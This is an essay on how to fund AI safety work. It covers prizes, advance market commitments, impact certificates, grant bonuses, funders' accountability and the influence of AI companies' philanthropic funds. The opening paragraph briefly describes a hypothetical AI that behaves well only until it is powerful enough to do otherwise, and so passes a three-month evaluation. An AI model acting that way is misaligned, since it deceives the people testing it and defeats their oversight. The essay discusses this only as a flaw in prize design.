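Nobody has written an adequate specification for a general solution to alignment. *Proposal for an AI Safety Prize* suggests rewarding a system that appears aligned for at least three months, at which point its alignment would be "indicated, but not proven". If failures come at a steady rate, three months without one would rule out, at the 5% level, only failures that happen more than about once a month. A system that behaved well only until it was powerful enough to do otherwise would also win the prize.

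A panel of experts could decide instead. But in a quick 2022 study of very large alignment prizes, Rethink Priorities doubted that outsiders would devote much effort to a contest judged by whether five alignment researchers liked the answer. It also found no consensus on which questions mattered most. Holden Karnofsky had suggested a prize of about $1 billion. Rethink Priorities guessed that, if moderately successful, this would attract about 175,000 hours of research, at $5,700 an hour, and that a tenth of the money might attract nearly as many. These rough guesses suggest that a bigger prize wouldn't make up for the lack of an agreed question.

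The critics have a point about the part of AI safety closest to computer security, where donors could pay for more results than they do. They are wrong about alignment as a whole, because nobody can say what a donor should pay for there.

### Who bears the risk?

A *prize* goes to whoever first meets the specification, or to the best entries. For example, suppose a hypothetical project to build a program with a proof costs $1 million and has a 40% chance of success. Under each set of terms in the table, on average, the donor pays $1 million and the team breaks even.

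| Terms | Donor pays after success | Donor pays after failure | Team's result after success | Team's result after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant of $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $0 | $0 |
| Prize of $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $0 | +$1.5 million | −$1 million |
| Grant of $800,000 and bonus of $500,000 | $1.3 million | $800,000 | +$300,000 | −$200,000 |

A prize moves the risk of failure from the donor to the team, but it doesn't save money by itself. If three teams with the same odds compete, there is a 78% chance that at least one succeeds, but each team has only a 26% chance of winning. A team therefore needs a prize of about $3.8 million to break even, and the donor pays $3 million on average, as much as three grants would cost. The advantage for the donor is that it doesn't have to judge which teams are good, and teams it doesn't know can enter.

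*Progress and Prizes in AI Alignment* says that competitors together often spend two to ten times the prize money, and counts this as an advantage. In a field short of researchers it is also a drawback, because much of that effort may be duplicated. The donor also has to keep the prize money in reserve, possibly for years, so a prize for AI safety needs a deadline.

An advance market commitment pays for use of a product. Suppose the donor promises $2,500 for each of the first 1,000 hospitals that install the program. If all 1,000 install it, the supplier gets $2.5 million, as it would from the prize. If only 400 do, it gets $1 million. The supplier bears the risk that nobody wants the program as well as the risk that it doesn't work. The donor's remaining risk is that the hospitals would have bought something just as good without a subsidy.

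CGD says advance market commitments (AMCs) are rare because they are expensive and slow to design and few institutions can administer them. The World Bank held the donors' money for the pneumococcal vaccine. CGD proposes a permanent "AMC bank" that would standardise contracts, arrange independent checks and make the payments.

For AI safety, the advance market commitment is still an idea. A commenter on *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* mentions a group that is considering one for AI safety credits. A credit would need an agreed unit, which AI safety doesn't have. A commitment to buy a defined device, such as the sealed recorder, is more plausible, though governments would have to be the main customers. A donor could still go first. The Gates Foundation supplied only $50 million of the $1.5 billion for the pneumococcal vaccine, and five governments supplied the rest.

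With *retroactive funding*, researchers do the work first, and a funder later pays for whatever has proved useful. The funder doesn't have to specify the result in advance, which suits research whose best findings are unexpected. The funder still has to judge which findings are useful, but that should be easier with a finished paper than a proposal.

Somebody also has to pay for the work before any reward arrives. An *impact certificate*, a tradable claim on any later reward, is meant to attract investors to fund it. Suppose a researcher who needs $20,000 sells half of a certificate to an investor for that amount. If a funder later pays $100,000 for the work, the researcher and the investor get $50,000 each. If no funder pays, the investor loses $20,000. If the chance of payment is 40%, the investor breaks even on average.

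The investor is betting on the later funder's opinion, so certificates can't be more reliable than that funder's judgement. As with venture capital, the investor doesn't pay for any harm the project does. A funder can reduce the risk of harm by announcing that it won't reward work that looked harmful when it began, even if the work turned out well.

### What AI safety prizes have produced

Most AI safety prizes have been small, and most have rewarded ideas. The AI Alignment Prize began in 2017. According to LessWrong, it received 40 entries in its first round and ten in its fourth, and was limited by a lack of prestige and the demands on the organisers' time. In *Announcement AI Alignment Prize Round 4 Winners*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev said they thought the prize had stimulated good work but were ending it because participation kept falling.

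In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ways to make a model honestly report what it knows. *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains that ARC wanted a training strategy for which its researchers couldn't think of a counterexample. This standard is clever because a proposal can fail for a specific reason that everyone can inspect. ARC reports that it received 197 proposals and gave awards to 56 of them, none more than $20,000 of a possible $50,000. The rest received nothing. If the average proposal took a 40-hour week, ARC paid about $35 an hour for the work on all 197.

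The Inverse Scaling Prize came closer to paying for a checkable result. NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* offered $100,000 for the best entry and $150,000 for others that identified important tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that the organisers checked entries on several series of models, including some they had held back, and that most of the winning effects appeared in most of the series. But *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* announced only third prizes, because no entry had revealed a robust problem of major long-term importance. The winning entries had met the specification and shown a real effect, but a commenter on the announcement later pointed out that still larger models did better again on most of the winning tasks.

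| Contest | Entries | Awards | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, from 2017 | 99 in four rounds | 17 | $20,000 in the last round |
| ARC's prize, 2022 | 197 | 32 prizes, 24 honourable mentions | $274,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | 99 | 11 third prizes | $250,000 on offer, no grand prize |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2023 | 118 | 7 prizes, 5 honourable mentions | $5,000–16,000 per prize, $1,000 per mention |
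| AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | 135 | First prizes and smaller ones | $50,000 per first prize |
| SafeBench, 2025 | Nearly 100 | 8 | $250,000 |

AI Alignment Awards offered up to $100,000 for exceptional work on two open problems, but its list of winners shows no prize above $16,000. The organisers were evidently willing to withhold money when no entry met the highest standard, as prize organisers should be.

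Open Philanthropy ran the AI Worldviews Contest to find the best challenges to its own views on AI. A member of its staff said afterwards that the winning essays had not changed the judges' views much, and that other colleagues might have picked different winners. Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy made a retroactive payment of $75,000 for a finished study, the forecasting tournament that Karger and colleagues ran, which it considered the best recent challenge to its views.

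SafeBench paid for a more concrete product, new benchmarks for AI safety. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* says that the judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how easy it was to score and how much good would come from progress on it. The judges could check the first two by using the benchmark, but the third was a forecast. A funder could now check that forecast by finding out which developers use the winning benchmarks and for what.

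#### Prizes for finished work

The Corrigibility Research Fund is experimenting with retroactive funding for research on corrigible AI, meaning AI that accepts correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), the fund promised at least $200,000 this year, about half in ordinary grants and half in prizes for completed work. Researchers don't apply for the prizes. The fund's manager, Max Harms, looks for good work himself and takes suggestions. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (2026), Harms reports that the fund awarded $27,000 in July and $48,000 in September to about two dozen researchers, and plans to give more than $60,000 in December.

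The prizes so far average about $3,100 per researcher, which won't support anyone for long. *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* reports that the fund received more than 100 applications asking for about $2.5 million and awarded eight grants totalling $132,000, an average of $16,500 each.

One of the larger prizes, $14,000, went to Rubi Hudson for a paper from October 2025, before the fund existed. The prize can't have prompted the paper, though it may help Hudson to do more. Harms calls the present prizes ad hoc and says they represent only his own perspective. He hopes that later ones will be regular, predictable and large enough for researchers to aim at them. In comments on the fund's launch, he said he had already set aside prize money for a critic of corrigibility, which is a sensible precaution because he does all the judging himself. He could find out whether prizes change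 what people work on by asking next year's winners when they started and what they would have done without the prospect of a prize.

### Grants with a bonus

A team of four people who each cost $200,000 a year needs $1.2 million to work for 18 months towards a prize. A company may be able to raise that from investors or borrow it against a signed contract, as some of Frontier's suppliers can, but a new charity usually can't. Relying on prizes alone would favour both people with savings and teams inside rich companies, some of which need no help.

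Suppliers also have an incentive to look for loopholes in the specification. A donor can publish a draft, pay outsiders to find ways of meeting it without doing anything useful, and correct it before promising the main sum. Before paying for a winning entry, the donor can also pay outsiders to check whether it exploits a remaining loophole.

AI agents will make loopholes easier to find and some results much cheaper to produce. In 2007 the physicist Garrett Lisi offered $100 to anyone who found sign errors in his online notes. An AI agent claimed the money in September 2026, as he recounts in FQxI's *I Paid the Clanker*. A donor who promises $2.5 million for a proof because people would need years to write it may end up paying that for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The donor could limit the overpayment by letting suppliers bid against one another, or by reviewing the price every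 year for suppliers who haven't yet signed.

Tying payment to results may lead donors to favor work they can check. Contracts for secure software are easier to defend to a board than grants for theoretical work on alignment, and researchers will move to the work that gets funded. Donors can resist this by dividing the budget between problems before they decide how to pay. If a donor thinks alignment theory deserves half of a $100 million budget, the lack of a good specification is a reason to give that half as grants rather than move it to software.

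Combining a grant with a bonus deals with the shortage of capital. In the table of terms above, a team with an $800,000 grant loses $200,000 if it fails, compared with $1 million under a prize, and the bonus still gives it a reason to finish. The Corrigibility Research Fund hopes to combine the two over time, using grants to start projects and prizes to support them once they have proved their quality. A bonus needs a checkable result just as a prize does, but a badly chosen result does less damage when most of the money doesn't depend on it.

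Nan Ransohoff wants to make such bonuses large. According to Dahl's summary of his interview with her, people who deliver a great outcome for humanity should become rich, and donors could pay founders or general managers a bonus in AI company shares. Many of the new donors hold their wealth in these shares, and the chance of such a bonus might attract people who would otherwise join an AI company.

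A bonus in Anthropic shares creates little conflict of interest for someone working on respiratory infections, but the conflict can be serious for someone working on AI safety. Suppose a manager is trying to get every large developer to accept independent testers, and her bonus is $2 million in Anthropic shares. If the testers find a fault that delays an Anthropic release and the shares fall by 10%, she loses $200,000. If they find a fault in a rival's model, she may gain. Even if she ignores her shares, people who dislike her conclusions will have a good reason to doubt them.

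The donor can avoid the problem by selling the shares and paying the bonus in cash. Paying in Anthropic shares is less appealing since the company's stock-market listing, because the shares are no longer hard to obtain. A manager could spend the cash on the same shares, so the bonus contract should forbid this for anyone whose work can affect the company.

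## Who holds funders to account when results are unclear?

A donor can use a contract to stop a manager from holding shares in the companies she is trying to change, but nobody holds the donor to such a contract. Businesses that make bad products lose customers and bad politicians can lose elections, but a donor who makes bad grants can continue until the money runs out. In global health, a donor can at least be asked to explain why malaria cases haven't fallen. AI safety donors rarely have a comparable measure of results, so an applicant can't prove that a rejection was a mistake, and a critic can't prove that the money went to the wrong people.

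When results are unclear, personal reputation counts for a lot. One person with experience of the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that its managers, who were busy and mostly part-time, relied on personal networks and other people's impressions, so applicants they knew of were much more likely to get money. This needn't involve favouritism, since a colleague's opinion is evidence about an applicant and often there isn't much else. But strangers get less of a hearing, and nobody finds out what the field lost as a result.

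Grantees seldom criticise their funders in public because they depend on them for money. In early 2025, Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that Good Ventures supplied over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and that many organisations got about 80% of their budgets from it. Funders also tend to keep their doubts about applicants private, so other donors may hear that a group failed to raise money without learning why.

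Suppose each funder rejects 40% of good policy groups and 80% of poor ones, and five funders reject the same group. If they judged it independently, a donor who initially thought the group was equally likely to be good or poor should now put the chance that it is good at about 3%. If the other four copied the first, the chance is about 33%. Outsiders usually can't tell which happened.

### Who works at the funders?

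In June 2025 Jason Green-Lowe looked up the AI grantmaking staff of five funders that had turned down his Center for AI Policy: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and Longview. He wanted to know how many of the staff understood political campaigning, and relied mainly on LinkedIn profiles and the biographies on the funders' websites.

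Green-Lowe counted a person as an expert in advocacy only if they had several years of full-time work in politics or government, including some direct persuasion. Writing policy papers at a Washington think tank didn't qualify. He counted each borderline case as half an expert, and each person with roughly a year of experience, such as a few internships, as 0.15 of an expert. He grouped recent graduates with the researchers.

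| Background | People | Counted as advocates | Counted as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear advocacy expertise | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Close calls | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Incidental political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

That makes 3.8 researchers for every advocate. The ratio depends heavily on five close calls, which included jobs that Longview was still advertising. It would be 2.2 if all five were advocates and 8.6 if all five were researchers. Green-Lowe also left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous recommenders, who help to choose its grants. Researchers outnumber advocates at any of these ratios, but the figure of 3.8 is uncertain.

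Green-Lowe had separately estimated that American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, and he concluded that grantmakers fund people like themselves. The two ratios are consistent with his conclusion, but also with a funder that had good reasons to prefer research and hired researchers to assess it. Tax law is another possible cause of the imbalance, since American charities can do only limited lobbying and private foundations face tighter limits on funding it. When Open Philanthropy rejected his application, it mentioned the tax treatment of lobbying groups and doubts about his group's political skill.

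In a second count, he found nobody on the AI teams who had made grants at a traditional foundation. Longview employed someone who had made grants for a decade at the Carnegie Corporation, but in nuclear security.

Green-Lowe sent his drafts to all five funders a week before publication. Several sent factual corrections, but he says none answered his main criticism. Open Philanthropy had already hired a governance expert that April. One grant manager warned that public complaints would make political experts harder to recruit. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said that few qualified people want to make grants full-time, and that assessing a candidate's judgement takes as long for a ten-hour-a-week job as for a full-time one. He added that suspicion of self-dealing makes high salaries awkward.

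These replies explain why the gap exists but don't show that it is harmless. Green-Lowe suggested hiring experienced grantmakers from mainstream foundations and leaving the technical questions to part-time advisers, which seems sensible. Funders already consult outsiders on politics, and one Survival and Flourishing Fund recommender told him that they mostly defer to people in Washington. But he thinks such advisers are often junior, and a grantmaker can ignore them without consequences.

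A funder could test whether its staff's backgrounds matter. It could give 40 old policy applications to its own staff and to experienced lobbyists, none of whom had seen them before, and ask both groups to rank them. If the rankings largely agreed, hiring more lobbyists would change little. If they differed, the funder could check which group had better predicted what the applicants went on to do.

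### Who controls the money from AI companies?

The OpenAI Foundation and the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund could each outspend every existing AI safety donor. Each holds most of its wealth in shares of a company whose conduct safety groups examine.

The OpenAI Foundation formally controls OpenAI because it appoints and can dismiss the company's directors. But when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. So mostly the same people were responsible for the business and for the charity's grants.

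The law does little to make the foundation spend. In the debate Asterisk hosted, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving said the foundation is technically still a public charity, but he suspects it will become a private foundation, which must pay out about 5% a year. On a stake of $130 billion, that would be $6.5 billion. His opponent, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich, pointed out that the foundation could legally keep its promise to give away $1 billion this year by moving the money into a *donor-advised fund*, an account from which a donor can recommend grants later, with no deadline. Berger doubted the foundation would consider this permissible.

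Anthropic wholly owns its fund, which is a limited liability company. In late October the fund's governance and recipients were undecided and stockholders still had to approve the plan, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026). Unless Anthropic gives the fund independent directors, whoever controls Anthropic will control the grants.

Anthropic's founders mainly control the company. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story, describes a separate company through which the seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes. Even a supplier with a large stake, such as Broadcom, can't outvote them while they act together. Broadcom bought about $1 billion of stock in November, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

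Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect its public mission. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that before the listing, the trust elected four of the seven directors, although one of those seats was vacant. The trust's governing agreement isn't public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the stock-market filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left.

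An American private foundation must list its grants in a public tax return and faces strict limits on dealings with insiders, but neither rule applies to an LLC. Anthropic chose the LLC form so that it could switch between kinds of giving. It could still adopt a foundation's rules voluntarily.

Anthropic's ban on using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving stops the company from using the fund for its own political ends. It also denies the fund's money to campaigners who want stricter laws than Anthropic does. The company can still make political donations from its own budget, and has given to Public First Action, a group that supports transparency rules for AI companies and regulation aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks. The group opposes federal override of state AI laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Anthropic describes its donation as a way to draw attention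 to the policy debate.

Those positions aren't obviously self-serving, since transparency rules would bind Anthropic too. But a group that lobbies for an international halt to AI development can't expect help from the fund, and a halt isn't among Public First Action's listed priorities.

Some gifts also bring the company users. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the members of its Claude Corps to work at nonprofits and give at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each plus free Claude credits. The nonprofits may find this very useful, but any that builds its work around Claude has one more reason not to offend Anthropic.

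### Will shareholders pay for critics?

Anthropic's founders and employees will decide for themselves where their pledged shares go. Critics expect these donors to believe that alignment is solvable, that more capable models help to solve it, and that technical research matters more than protest or strict regulation. A donor who believes this may in good faith see little value in a campaign to stop the companies. Applicants may also soften what they say to get the money. The field could end up with thousands of researchers working alongside AI companies and hardly anyone opposing them.

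One respondent accepts much of this but argues that alignment research is worth funding even if it might fail, and that donors without AI shares should pay for the lobbying that others neglect. Jaan Tallinn is also a counterexample. He led an early investment in Anthropic, yet the Survival and Flourishing Fund round he financed in 2025 gave about $1.6 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. One donor is poor evidence about thousands of employees, but owning shares in a company evidently doesn't rule out funding its opponents.

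The size of a holding relative to its owner's wealth matters too. *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, an article in the conservative Daily Signal, reports that the Omidyar Network and the Ford Foundation have also bought Anthropic shares. Ford bought $5 million worth in 2024 and has an endowment of roughly $16 billion. Even if those shares had grown fiftyfold in value, they would be worth less than 2% of the endowment. An employee with most of her savings in Anthropic stock has far more at stake.

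Self-interest and sincere belief could lead to the same grants, but they need different remedies. Selling Anthropic shares would address self-interest but not belief, since many people who joined the company presumably liked its approach before the shares were worth much.

Counting grants to critics is a poor way to detect bias. One writer searched a list of 158 AI grants that Coefficient Giving made in 2025 and found three for policy work. A reader then named several large policy grants that the search had missed, and the writer conceded that searching for the word "policy" wasn't robust. Even a correct count wouldn't show how good the rejected applications were.

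A better test would have reviewers who own no AI shares score a mix of accepted and rejected applications without knowing the funder's decisions. Suppose that, among applications with similar scores, the funder had accepted 60% of those that fit the companies' plans and 40% of those that opposed them. About 95 applications of each kind would be enough to detect that gap.

Researchers could also compare donors who sell their shares with similar donors who keep them. If only the sellers start to fund more critics, self-interest was probably part of the explanation. Both tests would miss critics who never applied because they expected a refusal. To learn about them, researchers would have to ask organisations in confidence what they had decided not to propose or publish.

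### The democratic objection

Reich would object to the power of large donors even if none of them owned AI shares. He describes big philanthropy as the use of private assets for public influence, which deserves scrutiny even when the motive is generous. His example is Bill Gates, who watched a documentary about a foreign school course while exercising, liked it, and launched a pilot in the United States. Reich also has ideas about schools, but he has no comparable way to act on them.

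The public also pays for part of the gift. Suppose a donor owns shares worth $1 million that cost almost nothing, would owe 25% tax on selling them, and can save 40% of a gift's value in other taxes. Selling would leave her with $750,000. Giving the shares away saves her $400,000, so the gift really costs her $350,000 and the public treasury forgoes the other $650,000. Berger agrees that the subsidy for the richest American donors can approach two to one. (An LLC gets no such deduction merely for holding shares, so this part of the objection has less force against Anthropic's fund until it gives to charities.)

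The objection is particularly strong in AI safety. If the donors are right about the danger, everyone is at risk, and the donors' choices help decide which harms get attention and how much freedom people should give up to prevent them. Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving estimates that between 30 and 60 people seriously assess AI safety grants. Voters can't remove them, and their mistakes won't show up in the results. Community foundations, which pool donations for a particular area, usually have local board members who know the area's needs and have to live with the consequences of their decisions. By that standard, almost everyone has a claim to be heard on AI risk.

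Berger sees large-scale giving as the same kind of act as the small donations anyone might make, and thinks people may act on their own idea of the good without public permission. He adds that democracies neglect people who can't vote in them. A child who needs a malaria vaccine has no member of Congress to call, and people who would move to a city if it built more homes can't vote for its council. The same argument applies to future generations, and to people outside the United States who must live with what American AI companies build. Reich replies that wanting to express one's values doesn't entitle anyone to tax subsidies and light oversight.

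Reich wants large donors to keep giving, and would have them pay for long, risky experiments that companies and governments avoid, then ask a legislature to take over the successful ones. He opposes demanding measurable results within a year, because this discourages such experiments. The public would hold donors to account at the end of an experiment, by adopting or refusing the idea.

This works fairly well for model evaluations, since government institutes now run some tests that donors paid for. It works less well for safety research, which AI companies can adopt without asking any public body. It works least well for lobbying, where donors' money helps win the approval that is supposed to justify their influence. Reich himself warns that the danger of plutocracy grows when donors try to change policy.

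### Giving up some control

A donor can give up some power by attaching no conditions to a gift and letting the recipient decide how to spend it. MacKenzie Scott, the former wife of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, has given away billions of dollars this way since 2020, typically in large gifts.

The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a nonprofit that studies and advises foundations, followed the recipients for three years and published its final report, *Breaking the Mold*, in 2025. It surveyed hundreds of organisations and interviewed some of their leaders. Most said the money had strengthened their finances and their ability to pursue their mission. Some other funders had feared that recipients would expand and then collapse when the money ran out, but few had done so by the end of the study.

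The study relied heavily on the opinions of grantees, who had just received large gifts and might hope for more. Scott's advisers had picked organisations that looked promising, so some would have done well anyway, and three years is a short time to tell whether growth lasts. The centre had itself received a gift from Scott. A fairer study could compare organisations that narrowly won grants with those that narrowly lost in the open call that Scott announced in 2023. More than 6,000 organisations entered, fellow applicants scored the first round, and 361 won grants of $1 million or $2 million.

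The findings apply only partly to AI safety. Most of Scott's recipients were established organisations, whereas many AI safety groups are new. Unrestricted money also lets a group expand harmful work as easily as good work. But such money may be especially valuable to a watchdog. Suppose a group that tests AI models spends $2 million a year and gets $1.6 million of it from one funder. With an unrestricted $6 million paid in advance, the group could publish whatever it found for three years without worrying about its next grant.

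Donors can also share decisions through *participatory grantmaking*, in which people affected by a problem help choose the grants. For AI, a donor could select 50 people by lot, pay them to hear evidence over several weekends, and let them divide part of the budget between different harms. Grantmakers have no special expertise in how to weigh fraud against extinction, which is partly a question of values, but they know more about whether a method for detecting deception is likely to work. Specialists could therefore choose the grants within each share. The donor's critics should pick some of the speakers, because whoever chooses the evidence can influence the result.

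### What would each remedy catch?

| Remedy | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Standards that shift between applicants | Motives that nobody writes down |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Friendships, jobs and shareholdings | Sincere beliefs shared with a company |
| Independent reviews | Failed projects and overconfident forecasts | Effects that nobody can observe yet |
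| Several unconnected funders | One funder's blind spots | Assumptions common to the whole field |
| Money reserved for dissenters | Errors in the basic strategy | Good critics whom nobody selects |

Green-Lowe used to help run grants for homelessness services that used public scoring rules. An applicant could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged and three for enrolling clients in health insurance. A Long-Term Future Fund manager overstated the case in telling him that no functional fund uses formal criteria. But apartments are easy to count, and a similar scheme for AI safety would mostly award points for proxies for results. Funders could begin by publishing the weight they give each criterion and privately sending every serious applicant its scores and the main reason for the decision. Green-Lowe estimates that $600,000 a year, about half a percent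 of what Open Philanthropy spent on AI governance, would pay for a couple of people there to work on such criteria for that area.

A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund has described how its managers usually handle conflicts of interest. They always withdraw from decisions about romantic partners, very likely withdraw from those about employers and housemates, and probably withdraw from those about close friends. They disclose other ties but normally still take part. A rule on shareholdings could bar anyone with more than a tenth of their wealth in an AI company from deciding whether to fund work that might hurt that company. A founder can hardly withdraw from her own giving, but she can hand such decisions to independent trustees.

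Independent reviewers can check a funder's record against its own predictions. They would learn more about the funder's fairness if they also saw the applications it rejected, particularly those from its critics.

New funders aren't necessarily independent of the old ones. The OpenAI Foundation's head of life sciences, for example, came from Coefficient Giving. Reich thinks wealthy donors want to be effective, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid a large staff, but can usually manage only two of these by themselves. He therefore recommends giving through intermediaries such as Coefficient Giving. This is practical, but if many donors did it, the same few people would make even more of the decisions. Berger, however, expects new donors to follow organisations like his with well under half of their money.

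A funder with $1 billion a year could set aside 5%, or $50 million, for people who reject its strategy. Some might want to shut down the AI companies, and others might think the risk of extinction is exaggerated. Outside bodies with differing views should choose who allocates the money, because a funder that picks its own critics will tend to pick agreeable ones. The funder could keep a veto over projects with a serious chance of causing harm, as long as it published each refusal.

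Anthropic's fund needs the last of these remedies most, together with independent trustees, because published reasons and outside reviews would still leave the founders in charge of paying their own critics. Anthropic could adopt both more easily before the fund makes its first large grants than after recipients depend on it.
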